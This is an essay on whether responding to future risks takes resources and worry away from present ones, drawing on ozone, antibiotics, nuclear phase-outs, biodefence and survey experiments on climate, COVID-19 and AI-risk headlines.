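Governments still had to act without full proof. In December 1986 Lee Thomas, the head of the EPA, wrote in the EPA Journal that nobody could yet attribute harm to ozone loss, but that waiting until the effects were obvious might leave too little time to act. In the same issue Rowland acknowledged that scientists did not fully understand the cause of the hole. In September 1987, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. A few weeks later, scientists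 announced the decisive evidence linking chlorine to the hole. Governments then tightened the treaty, and rich countries stopped nearly all CFC production by 1996.

In 2009 a team led by Paul Newman of NASA modelled a world in which CFC production had kept growing by 3% a year. In the model, two-thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065, and fair-skinned people in a city such as Washington would burn in about five minutes. This is best read as an upper limit, because it assumes that nobody would have reacted as the damage grew. Scientists expect the real ozone layer to return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the globe and around 2066 over Antarctica.

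The prevention paradox is less of a problem for ozone depletion than for the year 2000 repairs. Scientists can measure the fall in atmospheric chlorine, and the ozone hole still opens every spring, so it is hard to claim that the hazard was imaginary.

### Why ozone was protected sooner than children's brains

Writers on the Montreal Protocol usually credit its success to measurable damage, a small number of producers and available substitutes. DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. Most CFC emissions in the early 1970s came from spray cans, which could use other gases or simple pumps instead, so governments could make large cuts without bringing back refrigerators that used poisonous gases. In 1986 DuPont said it could supply new refrigerants within about five years if regulation created a market for them.

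Leaded petrol, like CFCs, had few producers and known alternatives, yet it lasted for more than 60 years in the United States. Who measured the harm and who could profit from the replacement seem to have mattered more. University chemists, government agencies and polar researchers studied ozone, whereas the Ethyl company's medical director dominated research on lead. DuPont could sell substitutes for CFCs, while Ethyl would have lost most of its business to alcohol or better refining. Diplomats could also point to the ozone hole, a visible loss that no company could attribute to nature for long.

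Scientific uncertainty, the cost to industry and the need for international agreement are enough to explain the 13 years between the 1974 warning and the treaty. Competition with a near risk was not a cause. Many of the new refrigerants trap a great deal of heat, and in 2016 governments agreed to cut those too. Many new household refrigerators contain isobutane, which is flammable, but the amount is so small that good design keeps the danger low.

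### Fleming's warning and the use of antibiotics

Antibiotics pose a harder problem, because using them saves lives now but causes harm later. An antibiotic kills the most vulnerable bacteria first. The survivors multiply, and some can pass their protective genes to other species. Each use therefore makes the drug slightly less likely to work for someone else.

In his 1945 Nobel lecture, quoted by AI Impacts, Alexander Fleming warned that people might one day buy penicillin in shops, take too little and make their microbes resistant. He was right about the danger, but his explanation was incomplete, because a full dose can also favour resistant bacteria. The harm came quickly. At one London hospital, the share of staphylococcus infections resistant to penicillin rose from 14% in 1946 to 59% in 1948.

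Doctors knew bacteria could become resistant to antibiotics, but judged that the benefits outweighed this harm. For a patient with blood poisoning, giving antibiotics was plainly the right choice. Before antibiotics, about four in five people with pneumococcal bacteria in their blood died, compared with about one in five of those given penicillin. Chemists were also finding new antibiotics every few years, so it was reasonable in the 1950s to expect a replacement when a drug failed. That expectation became much less reasonable after the 1980s, when discoveries slowed.

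The use of antibiotics on farms is harder to defend. Farmers found that small, regular doses made healthy animals grow faster. In 1969 a British committee chaired by the biologist Michael Swann concluded that this practice bred resistant bacteria that could reach people. It recommended that farmers stop using medically important antibiotics to promote growth, and that animals receive these drugs only on a vet's prescription.

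Britain adopted the main recommendations, but vets could still prescribe the same drugs to prevent disease, and farmers switched to other growth promoters. One of them, avoparcin, was so similar to the hospital drug vancomycin that it favoured bacteria resistant to both. The European Union banned avoparcin in 1997 and the last antibiotic growth promoters in 2006. In the United States, regulators proposed restrictions in 1977, but Congress told them to wait for more research, and farmers could use medically important antibiotics for growth until 2017. *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, a European report from 2001, includes these growth promoters among its cases of missed warnings.

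Commercial interest explains the delay in restricting farm antibiotics better than attention to a near harm does, because antibiotics used for growth promotion did not treat sick animals. Farmers and drug companies gained from the practice, and shoppers may have paid slightly less for meat, while the harm fell on future patients whom nobody could identify.

### Counting deaths from resistance

An international team estimated in *The Lancet* in 2024 that antibiotic resistance directly caused 1.14 million deaths in 2021 and was associated with 4.71 million. The lower figure is the estimated number of people who would have survived if the drugs had worked against their infections. The higher one is the number who would have survived if they had not been infected, so it includes many who would have died even if the drugs had worked. Both rely on models, because many poor countries have few laboratories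 that test for resistance. The team forecast that deaths directly caused by resistance would reach 1.91 million a year by 2050.

Even the lower figure overstates the net harm of having used antibiotics, because it compares deaths with those in a world where the drugs still work. Without antibiotics, most of those patients would have faced the same infection with no effective treatment, so resistance mostly takes away part of the drugs' benefit. Some resistant strains may also cause infections that would not otherwise have occurred, which would be an extra harm. In poor countries, a lack of antibiotics may still kill more people than resistance does, so a general cut in use could cause more deaths than it prevents.

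The avoidable loss comes from antibiotics that do the present patient little or no good. American researchers found that about 30% of the antibiotic prescriptions written in doctors' offices and clinics in 2010 and 2011 were unnecessary, many of them for colds and other viral infections. Cutting these prescriptions would protect future patients without harming present ones. Denmark applied the same idea to farms in the late 1990s, when it stopped farmers using antibiotics to make animals grow faster. The change cost pig farmers about one euro per animal, and resistant bacteria became less common in livestock, though any benefit to human patients has been harder to detect.

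## Budgets and policies that shifted between present and future risks

Most precautions leave some people less safe now, because they divert money, electricity or staff that already protect against other dangers. Cutting unnecessary prescriptions is an exception. In a few cases, researchers have estimated the loss by comparing what happened with what would probably have happened without the precaution.

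### Germany's reactors

In March 2011 a tsunami knocked out the cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Germany, where many people had long feared such an accident, permanently shut eight of its 17 reactors within months. It closed the last three in April 2023.

Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The private and external costs of Germany’s nuclear phase-out*, used hourly records from power plants to estimate the effect. They trained a machine-learning model on how each plant had responded to demand and other conditions, then used it to predict what the plants would have produced if the reactors had kept running. The missing nuclear power came mainly from German coal plants and from imports. Most studies of this kind then do some version of the following calculation:

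extra deaths = lost nuclear output × share replaced by coal × deaths per unit of coal power

The last term comes from models of how soot and gases spread from chimneys, how many people breathe them and how much that raises their risk of dying. In a 2019 draft, Jarvis and colleagues estimated about 1,100 extra deaths and a total cost of $12 billion a year. The published version lowered the cost to €3 billion to €8 billion a year, still mostly from air pollution deaths.

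Other estimates differ widely. *The German Nuclear Phase-Out*, by the pro-nuclear campaign group WePlanet, estimates 19,200 deaths by 2023. It assumes that coal replaced 98% of the 800 terawatt-hours (TWh) that Germany lost, so its estimate equals about 24 deaths per TWh of coal power. *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg* estimates 5,800 deaths since 2011.

Both studies imply roughly 25 deaths from coal per million tonnes of carbon dioxide. WePlanet attributes 730 million tonnes to the closures, and the other study attributes 230 million. Nearly all of the gap between their death tolls comes from their different estimates of how much coal the reactors would have displaced.

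Defenders of the phase-out dispute this point. Ramana and Delumeau (2020) call it misleading to blame the closures for more coal, because Germany cut coal and nuclear power at the same time by expanding renewable energy. Austria's climate ministry, BMK, likewise denies in a fact sheet that the closures increased the use of fossil fuels. Coal use did fall, but the effect of the closures depends on how much further it would have fallen with the reactors running. Suppose coal output fell from 250 units to 150, but would have fallen to 90 with the reactors running. The closures would then have added 60 units, even though coal output fell by 100.

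A better objection is that the reactor closures and the growth of wind power were linked. The German coalition that passed the original phase-out law in 2002 had also introduced generous payments for renewable power. If keeping the reactors would have meant building fewer wind turbines, the closures caused fewer deaths than a model with a fixed amount of wind power suggests, but nobody can observe what would have happened. The effect of closing reactors also depends on what replaces them in the United States. Freese, Chossiere and colleagues (2023), in *Nuclear Power Generation Phase-Outs Redistribute US Air Quality and Climate-Related Mortality Risk*, modelled the closure of every American reactor and found 5,200 extra deaths a year if existing coal, gas and oil plants filled the gap, and less harm with more renewable power.

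### What an avoided accident is worth

The closures also had the benefit of removing the chance of an accident like Fukushima in Germany. Jarvis and colleagues conclude that policymakers would have to considerably overestimate the risk or cost of an accident for this benefit to exceed the harm.

A rough calculation suggests that closing Germany's reactors cost more than the accident risk it removed. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated the cost of the Fukushima accident at about 21.5 trillion yen (some €175 billion). For the closures to be worth a cost of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, the reactors would otherwise have had to cause an accident of that size every 22 to 58 years. By 2011 the world's reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years and had two accidents of the highest severity, Chernobyl and Fukushima. At that rate, the ten reactors that Germany had closed by the end of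 2017 would have one about every 750 years.

The accident would therefore have to cost 13 to 34 times as much as Fukushima for the closures to break even. This estimate leaves out nuclear waste, and an accident in a crowded part of Germany could cost more than Fukushima did. People may also reasonably pay extra to avoid one enormous disaster. Still, the gap is wide, and air pollution from coal is certain to cause harm.

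### Japan after Fukushima

Japan had shut all its reactors by May 2012. Fossil fuels' share of its electricity rose from 62% to 88% in four years. Most of that fuel was imported, so electricity became more expensive. *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) estimated how many people died because they heated their homes less.

Neidell and colleagues compared regions that had depended on nuclear power to very different degrees. Between January 2011 and December 2014, electricity prices rose by 38% in the Tokyo region but by only 14% in Okinawa, which had no reactors. A 10% rise in price reduced household electricity use by about 3% two months later. The researchers found that below-freezing weather killed more people when electricity cost more. The extra deaths were mainly from heart and circulatory disease.

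Freezing temperatures caused an estimated 1,683 deaths a year in Japan's 21 largest cities, including 320 due to higher electricity prices, or 1,280 over four years. These cities had 28% of the population, so the same rate everywhere would imply more than 4,500 deaths from higher prices nationwide over the same period. The evacuation around Fukushima had led to an estimated 1,232 deaths by March 2015, and one projection puts eventual deaths from radiation at 130.

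An earlier version, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), concluded from this comparison that stopping the reactors had contributed to more deaths than the accident. This conclusion depends on the national figure, because the 1,280 deaths estimated for the cities are slightly fewer than the accident's combined toll of 1,362. Extrapolating from the cities to the whole country is also uncertain, because homes in the cold north more often use kerosene or gas, so electricity prices matter less there. However, the result for the cities did not change when Neidell and colleagues left out the northern ones.

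The economists' comparison with deaths from the Fukushima accident is also the wrong one for judging the policy, because shutting other reactors could only prevent future accidents. Japan had run reactors for about 1,500 reactor-years before 2011 and had one accident of this severity. At that rate, running the 37 reactors then in operation for another four years would carry roughly a 10% chance of another, or about 140 expected deaths if it were as bad as Fukushima. On deaths alone, the shutdown looks worse by this measure than by the economists'.

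Besides the deaths, the accident forced more than 150,000 people from their homes. Officials in 2011 didn't know which other plants had the same weakness. That was a good reason to stop and inspect them, but a weaker reason to keep nearly all of them shut for years.

*Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) gives a different account of the same shortage. To avoid blackouts, the government asked regions to cut summer electricity use by up to 15%, and told households to set air conditioners at 28°C or to use fans. People complied, and in the Tokyo and Tohoku areas the average setting rose from 24.1°C to 26.4°C in the first summer. He and Tanaka compared regions with higher and lower targets and estimated that the campaigns caused nearly 7,710 premature deaths a year, mainly in hot weather.

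The two studies differ on the season of the deaths as well as their number, since Neidell and colleagues found no clear effect of prices on deaths from heat. This may be because they measured different things. According to He and Tanaka, higher prices account for only 10% to 30% of the fall in electricity use, and appeals to save power mattered more. But adding the two totals could count some deaths twice, because regions that had relied on nuclear power tended to have both higher prices and higher power-saving targets.

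If He and Tanaka are right, much of the harm came from how the government shared out the shortage rather than from the shortage itself. Officials could have asked factories and offices to cut back more and told elderly people to keep their air conditioning on.

### Biodefence after the anthrax letters

A closed reactor affects other risks through the electricity supply. Research money works less directly, and it is harder to tell whether anyone lost.

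In autumn 2001, somebody posted anthrax spores to American journalists and senators, and five people died. Biodefence funding at the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases rose from $53 million in 2001 to $1.4 billion in 2004, according to Down To Earth. The attack thus led to more spending on preparations for a much larger one that might never happen.

In March 2005 more than 750 microbiologists protested to the director of the NIH about how it was distributing research grants. *An Open Letter to Elias Zerhouni* (Altman, Bassler and colleagues, 2005) compared the grants awarded in 1996–2000 with those awarded from 2001 to January 2005. Grants for a handful of bacteria that might serve as weapons rose from 33 to 497, while those for other disease-causing microbes fell from 627 to 457 and those for harmless microbes used as models in biology fell from 490 to 289. The signatories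 thought these priorities were backwards. Enserink and Kaiser (2005), in *Has Biodefense Gone Overboard?*, report their complaint that plague, anthrax and tularaemia, a rare disease carried by rabbits and ticks, received huge budgets although each was a negligible threat to health.

The total number of grants for ordinary microbes fell by a third. But the second period was most of a year shorter than the first, so the annual rate fell by only about a fifth. The number of grants is also an imperfect measure of funding, because grants vary in size.

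NIAID's *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005) replies that the NIH would have received $1.5 billion less in 2003 without the biodefence money. In terms of Häggström's equation, the total budget grew by as much as biodefence did, so other research lost nothing. California Healthline's *Scientists Send Petition to NIH Over Concerns About Shift in Funds* reports that Anthony Fauci, who ran NIAID, added that other departments would otherwise have spent the money on similar work without the NIH's scientific review. These answers did not satisfy everyone at the NIH, and Miller's *NIH scientists criticize agency* describes a second letter, from 77 of its own scientists.

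NIAID's reply is convincing for 2003, when Congress was finishing a five-year doubling of the NIH's whole budget, but less so for the years afterwards, when the total barely kept up with rising costs and biodefence kept its share. Even in 2003 both sides could have been right, because Congress can add a billion dollars in one vote but training a microbiologist takes years. If existing microbiologists applied for biodefence grants instead of their usual ones, research on ordinary bacteria would lose people even if its budget wasn't cut. The grant counts fit this explanation, but they also fit a transfer of money.

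### The smallpox campaign of 2003

Competition for staff was more obvious in public health. In December 2002 President George W. Bush announced a plan to vaccinate about half a million health workers against smallpox so that they could respond safely to an attack. No one had caught smallpox since 1978, but officials feared that Iraq or terrorists might have the virus.

Fewer than 40,000 civilian workers had accepted the vaccine by the end of 2003, about 8% of the target. Many doubted the threat, and the vaccine had known dangers. Doctors also found that it could inflame the heart, which they had not expected. As in the swine flu programme of 1976, officials had asked healthy people to accept a small but certain risk to protect against a large one that might never arise.

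Local health departments had to run the campaign largely with their existing nurses and planners. Many reported postponing other work, including tuberculosis control, routine vaccination and preparation for other kinds of attack. These reports are good evidence that services lost staff time, although the officials who made them also wanted more federal money. Nobody has estimated how many people fell ill as a result. Running the clinics may have given some departments useful practice in mass vaccination.

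### What biodefence contributed to natural outbreaks

Fauci had argued that much of the research would also help against natural diseases. Events have partly borne him out.

In June 2003 people in the American Midwest caught monkeypox, now called mpox, from pet prairie dogs. Health officials gave smallpox vaccine to 30 people who had been near infected animals or patients, because the two viruses are closely related. The government also paid a Danish company, Bavarian Nordic, to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. When mpox spread around the world in 2022, American clinics gave more than a million doses of this newer vaccine. But nearly all of the roughly 20 million doses once held in the national stockpile had expired, and many people at risk could not get a dose early in the outbreak.

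Research on Ebola, which American planners treated as a possible weapon, also proved useful. In 2018 and 2019, during an epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, doctors tested two antibody treatments that American biodefence agencies had helped develop. About a third of the patients who got either one died, compared with half of those who got an older treatment.

So the investment had value even though no large biological attack came. The microbiologists could still be right that the same money and people would have done more good elsewhere. Research on ordinary viruses also had unexpected benefits. Some of the techniques behind the COVID-19 vaccines came from work on respiratory syncytial virus, a common cause of illness in babies. A fair test would compare the returns on the two kinds of research, but nobody has done one.

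### Relief and preparedness

People who make the opposite complaint, that spending on present harms leaves too little to prepare for later ones, usually cite natural disasters. *Why are Americans reluctant to invest in disaster preparedness?* (2021) cites research by Michael Bechtel, who found that 97% of federal disaster spending between 1985 and 2010 went to relief and 3% to preparedness.

Healy and Malhotra blamed voters for the imbalance after studying how counties voted in presidential elections once they had received each kind of money. Their estimate of $15 saved per $1 comes from comparing the damage places suffered after different amounts of preparedness spending. Even if all $15 were saved 30 years later, it would be worth about $3.50 today at an interest rate of 5%, still more than the $1 spent.

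The estimate is weak mainly because nobody assigned the money at random. Counties that won preparedness grants may have been better run, or may have had cheap improvements available that others lacked. The National Institute of Building Sciences, which used engineering models instead of spending records, put the return on federal grants at about $4 per $1 in 2005 and $6 in 2019. These figures are lower but still imply that the United States spent too little.

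Later tests, including the research behind the 2035 Initiative's defence of voters, cast more doubt on the explanation than on the return on preparedness spending. Bechtel's work also suggests that opponents of this spending mostly lack information about its benefits, and that experiencing a disaster makes little difference.

These findings can all be true, because Healy and Malhotra measured votes, while the later researchers asked people what they wanted. A voter may favour stronger flood defences but never notice the floods they prevent, whereas a relief cheque arrives with the government's name on it. If so, politicians could win more credit for preparedness by publicising it, though nobody has shown that this works in an election.

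The imbalance between relief and preparedness spending is better evidence that preparedness was neglected than that relief crowded it out. Relief spending grew about 13-fold between 1988 and 2012 while preparedness spending stayed flat, so preparedness received a smaller share of the total but no less money. Congress usually pays for major relief through emergency bills outside its ordinary spending limits, so voting for less relief after a hurricane would not automatically have freed money for flood defences.

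### The price of a year of life

Each of these cases compares two risks. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) compared 587 American measures by their net cost per year of life saved. Some saved more money than they cost, and others cost more than $10 billion per year of life saved.

| Type of measure | Median cost per year of life saved |
|---|---|
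| Medical care | $19,000 |
| Preventing injuries | $48,000 |
| Controlling toxic substances | $2,800,000 |
| All 587 | $42,000 |

According to a summary of the follow-up work published by NCPA, an American free-market think tank, phosphorus refining plants, for example, spent $2.8 million a year on controlling radioactive emissions, which saved at most one life per decade. That is $28 million per life, or $5.4 million per year of life.

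For the follow-up, Tengs and the risk analyst John Graham studied 185 measures for which they could estimate national spending. Each year, the United States spent about $21.4 billion on these measures and prevented about 56,700 deaths. It could have prevented about 60,200 more by spending the same sum on the most cost-effective measures first.

Medical care mostly helps people who are ill or at risk now, while controls on toxic substances often prevent cancers decades later. Per year of life saved, the median toxin control cost almost 150 times as much as the median medical measure. This gap alone does not prove that the United States overspent on distant harms, because part of it arises from the researchers' decision to discount future years of life at 5% a year. But at that rate, a delay of 20 years raises the cost per year of life by a factor of less than three, which is far too little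 to explain the whole gap.

More damagingly, the law professor Lisa Heinzerling pointed out that most of the expensive toxin controls on the list were proposals that regulators had never adopted. They show that some possible rules were poor value, but not that the government had wasted money. Most of the gain from reallocation would therefore come from expanding cheap measures, not from repealing environmental rules. The scale also counts only deaths. Much of the damage from leaded petrol was to children's intelligence, so counting years of life would undervalue its removal.

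Moving the money would have been difficult in any case, because a phosphorus company pays for its own filters, and an insurer or a government programme pays for a patient's medicine. If regulators had let the company remove its filters, the company would have kept the $2.8 million.

### When one risk took from another

The clearest losses came when responses to two risks needed the same resource and nobody could increase its supply quickly. In 1939, for example, London's hospitals emptied beds for air-raid casualties because they could not add new ones in a week.

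| Case | What the two risks shared | Effect on the other risk |
|---|---|---|
| German reactors | Demand for electricity that other plants had to meet | Thousands of deaths from coal pollution, on most estimates |
| Japanese reactors | A limited electricity supply | Thousands of deaths from cold or heat, with the totals disputed |
| Biodefence research | A growing budget, but a limited number of microbiologists | Fewer grants for ordinary microbes, for disputed reasons |
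| Smallpox vaccination | Nurses and planners in health departments | Postponed services, with the harm unmeasured |
| Disaster relief | Little, because relief had its own emergency money | Preparedness stayed flat |
| Filters at phosphorus plants | Nothing, because companies and insurers paid separately | No sign of a loss |

Lack of money alone seldom forced a choice between present and future risks. Congress found new funds for both biodefence and disaster relief, much as it had let the EPA's climate budget grow without cutting spending on hazardous waste. A fixed budget does force a trade-off, but a legislature can often increase the budget. It cannot do the same with the electricity available on a given night or the number of nurses on duty in a given month.

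These shortages also ease with time. Universities can train more microbiologists, and Germany has built enough wind and solar power to replace much of its coal. Crowding out is therefore likely to be worst in the first months or years after an alarm, when governments have the least information and also make their largest changes.

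## Surveys and experiments on whether one worry displaces another

The finite pool of worry hypothesis is that people have a limited emotional capacity for threats, so worrying more about one makes them worry less about others. *There's been a shift in how we think about climate change* credits the phrase to the psychologist Elke Weber, who used it in 2006.

The rival theory, affect generalisation, is that someone frightened by one threat becomes quicker to see danger elsewhere. In *The politics of intersecting crises*, Bergquist, De Roche and colleagues (2022) add a third possibility, that people form their views of each threat independently.

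Before 2020, several findings supported the idea of a finite pool of worry. *Did concern about COVID-19 drain from a 'finite pool of worry'* (Gregersen, Doran and colleagues, 2022) cites studies in which concern about climate change fell during recessions or after people had lived through a flood. After Japan's 2011 earthquake, greater anxiety about nuclear accidents was associated with less anxiety about global warming and food additives. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* adds that some researchers have seen climate worry fall during armed conflicts.

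The best-known example followed the 2008 financial crisis. In Pew Research Center polls, the share of Americans who saw solid evidence of global warming fell from 71% in April 2008 to 57% in October 2009. But a recession also makes climate policy feel less affordable, which gives people a reason to doubt the science even if economic worry doesn't displace worry about the climate. Congress was also fighting over a climate bill in 2009, and the two parties were moving apart on climate change. Bergquist and colleagues report that later studies have found mixed evidence of a link between economic distress and climate opinion.

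### Climate concern during COVID-19

The pandemic offered a better test because it arrived suddenly, for reasons unrelated to anyone's opinion of climate change, and soon dominated the news. Several research teams had already surveyed people about the climate and could ask them the same questions again. It was still not a true experiment, because every country was affected, so none could serve as a control group.

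Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, after about three months of lockdown. Answers to three of four questions about how serious climate change was did not clearly change. The average answer to the fourth, about the threat to "you and your family", fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Respondents also became very slightly more convinced that climate change was real and caused by people, whereas such belief had weakened after 2008.

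Asked which was the bigger threat to the future of the world, 55% of respondents chose climate change and 33% chose COVID-19. For the future of the UK, the two were almost level. These answers do not show which threat worried people more in June 2020, since a person could expect the pandemic to pass within a few years and still be far more worried about it that month.

Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change had become a permanent worry for many people. Alternatively, something else may have raised concern while the pandemic lowered it. Between the two surveys, there were school strikes and Extinction Rebellion protests in Britain, as well as news of wildfires in Australia. The researchers found no significant link between having heard about these events and how much people's views changed.

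Gregersen and colleagues found a small fall in worry about climate change. They compared the answers of 7,998 Norwegians in January 2020, before the coronavirus reached Norway, and January 2021. In the full samples, average worry fell from 3.48 to 3.39 out of 5, a drop of less than a tenth of the usual spread between respondents. The drop was clear only among people born before 1980.

If worry about COVID-19 had displaced worry about the climate, the people most afraid of infection should have lost the most concern for the climate. Gregersen and colleagues found no such relationship among the 2,065 respondents they could check. Those who worried more about infection were, if anything, slightly more worried about the climate. Younger people feared the virus about as much as most older people, yet their climate worry held steady. However, Norway had relatively few deaths, and respondents were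 not very afraid of catching the virus, so there may have been little new worry to displace the old. The researchers also didn't test whether worry about jobs or money explained the fall in climate worry.

People in Germany became more worried about their health and the economy, but *Environmental preferences and COVID 19* (2023) found that their concern about the climate and the environment did not fall, and rose somewhat for a time.

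Bergquist and colleagues followed Canadians from late 2019 to May 2020 and found that neither the importance they gave climate change nor their support for carbon pricing fell more where COVID-19 had spread most. The study could have detected a change in importance of about a fifth of a standard deviation, so it rules out a large local effect. But it could not have detected a nationwide effect, because the statistical model removed any change that all Canadians shared. The lockdown and the news could have caused such a change, since they reached people even in towns with hardly any cases. In the median respondent's area, only about 0.04% of people had a recorded infection.

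### Adding climate policy to a relief package

Worry matters to governments mainly if it changes what voters will accept. In 2021 Bergquist and colleagues showed 1,695 Americans and 1,058 Canadians pairs of imaginary COVID-19 relief packages and asked which they preferred. Each package combined randomly chosen amounts of spending, help for individuals and businesses, infrastructure and climate measures. This design, called a conjoint experiment, lets researchers estimate how much each component adds to a package's appeal.

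Americans gave a basic relief package 66 points out of 100. They gave 78 to a package that included clean energy investment and required companies to cut pollution in return for aid, even though it cost six times as much. Canadians gave the two packages 61 and 75. The higher scores may partly reflect a liking for public investment in general, since Americans favoured spending on roads and bridges almost as much as spending on clean energy. But the requirement to cut pollution was also popular, and a liking for public investment would not explain that.

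The researchers also tried to make worry spread from COVID-19 to climate change. In four experiments, they told some people that the two are alike because both grow exponentially and early action works best. Worry about the climate rose by only 0.085 of a standard deviation on average, and results were inconsistent across the experiments. This is weak support for affect generalisation, but a rise is the opposite of what we would expect if worry were a finite pool.

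One experiment did support the idea of a finite pool of worry. As Gregersen and colleagues describe it, Bostrom and others prompted American internet users to think about either climate change or COVID-19, and people tended to support policies against whichever threat they were thinking about. The researchers saw this as a sign of limited worry, but limited attention could explain it just as well.

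### Worry held up better than attention

In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) tested worry and attention separately. Their finite pool of attention hypothesis is that time and coverage given to one threat are taken from others, whether or not people worry less about them. An early version, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (2020), describes the data: about 15,000 survey responses from two cities each in China, Italy and the United States between December 2019 and August 2020, a separate American survey of about 5,000 people, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles.

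As COVID-19 cases rose, people said they thought about climate change less but worried about it slightly more. They also thought less about terrorism but worried about it as much as before. Attention to both subjects also fell in news articles and tweets. Attention to the economy and unemployment rose, presumably because the pandemic threatened jobs.

*A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* reports regressions on the American survey in which each extra point of worry about COVID-19 went with 0.49 points more worry about climate change and 0.17 more about the economy, but almost no extra worry about illegal immigration. A general tendency to worry therefore doesn't fully explain the pattern. Politics could explain part of it, because Democrats tended to take both the pandemic and climate change more seriously. The researchers adjusted for party and ideology, but such adjustments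 are never perfect. Better evidence comes from the people they surveyed repeatedly, who became more worried about the climate as they became more worried about the virus.

Other social media data confirm the loss of attention. Evensen and colleagues found that tweets containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% of British tweets in the year before March 2020 to 0.064% in the following months. Tweets about COVID-19 made up only 1.5% of the total, too few to halve the share just by diluting it. In *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, Spisak, State and colleagues (2022) counted every link shared on Facebook in the United States and found that sharing of climate content fell by 80% in spring 2020. It recovered briefly that autumn, during record wildfires and droughts.

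Smirnov and Hsieh (2022), in *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry*, thought that worry had fallen too. They collected nearly 19 million tweets mentioning climate change: about 8 million from 2019, 5.6 million from 2020 and 5.3 million from 2021 (Stony Brook Medicine, *Study Shows Pandemic Led to Less Public Concern About Climate Change*, 2022). The number fell even though more people were using Twitter. On days with more COVID-19 cases and deaths, people also expressed less fear and anger in their climate tweets. A follow-up study of nearly 24 million tweets, *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025), found the same link, which was strongest in 2020 and weaker in each of the next two years.

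The number of posts clearly measures attention, but their tone is harder to interpret. If the angriest campaigners switched to posting about the pandemic, the remaining posts would be calmer on average even if nobody had become less worried. Surveys avoid this problem because the same people answer both times. However, asking people about climate change makes them think about it, so surveys measure how worried people are after being reminded of it.

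That may explain most of the disagreement between the surveys and the tweets. During the pandemic, people seem to have stayed about as concerned about the climate while spending less time on it. Whether this matters depends on how politicians judge public opinion. A minister who relied on polls would have seen steady demand for climate policy in 2020, while one who relied on letters, headlines and protests might have concluded that it had gone.

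### Headlines about AI catastrophe

Climate change and COVID-19 are separate threats, whereas the distraction hypothesis concerns two kinds of harm from one technology. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested it directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards.

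The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short introduction. A second group read about present harms such as bias, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in tone.

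Everyone then rated statements about catastrophes, present harms and benefits. Across the three experiments, the questions covered whether AI was capable of causing each outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how significant it would be if it happened.

As expected, the catastrophe headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The table shows their effect on ratings of present harms, compared with the control group. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of tests.

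| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Change in points | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, scale of 1 to 5 | First | +0.18 | Under 0.01 |
| Capability, scale of 1 to 5 | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability, scale of 1 to 10 | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, scale of 1 to 10 | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, scale of 1 to 10 | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, scale of 1 to 10 | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
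| Impact, scale of 1 to 10 | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven estimates are positive, including the only one that is clearly different from zero. That estimate comes from the first experiment's question about capability, which Hoes and Gilardi later thought might mix up how likely an outcome was with how large its impact would be. The results therefore fit the view that the two worries are independent at least as well as the view that one increases the other.

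The fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment is the best evidence for distraction. Reading about extinction may have made people think that biased software mattered less. But the effect did not reappear in the larger third experiment, whose results rule out a fall of more than about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. A simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points, which could easily be chance. Participants in the second experiment rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, while those in the third rated them all.

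Participants initially thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophes, and more likely to do so, but they rated the potential impact of the two about equally. Hoes and Gilardi concluded that people are much more concerned about present harms. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that these ratings show only that people consider catastrophe less likely. That seems right, since people can worry a great deal about an unlikely disaster, as did the laypeople who put nuclear power first in the 1970s.

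### What one set of headlines cannot test

The experiments tested the finite pool of worry much better than the finite pool of attention, because the questionnaire reminded everyone of bias, misinformation and job losses, whichever headlines they had read. Newspaper readers get no such reminder when a story about extinction replaces one about wrongful arrests. Similarly, a legislative committee that spends its hearings on one subject has fewer left for another.

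Participants also read the headlines once and answered in the same session. By 2024 they had already been exposed to more than a year of news about both kinds of risk, so the experiments measured the effect of a few more headlines, not of the whole debate. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

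*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but not as an answer to whether funding, expertise or regulators' attention is diverted. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, quoted in the LessWrong post, says he was wrong to believe the distraction argument. He distinguishes individuals' opinions from the influence of advocacy coalitions, and doubts that distraction has happened in either. He bases his view of the coalitions on policy developments since 2023, not on these experiments.

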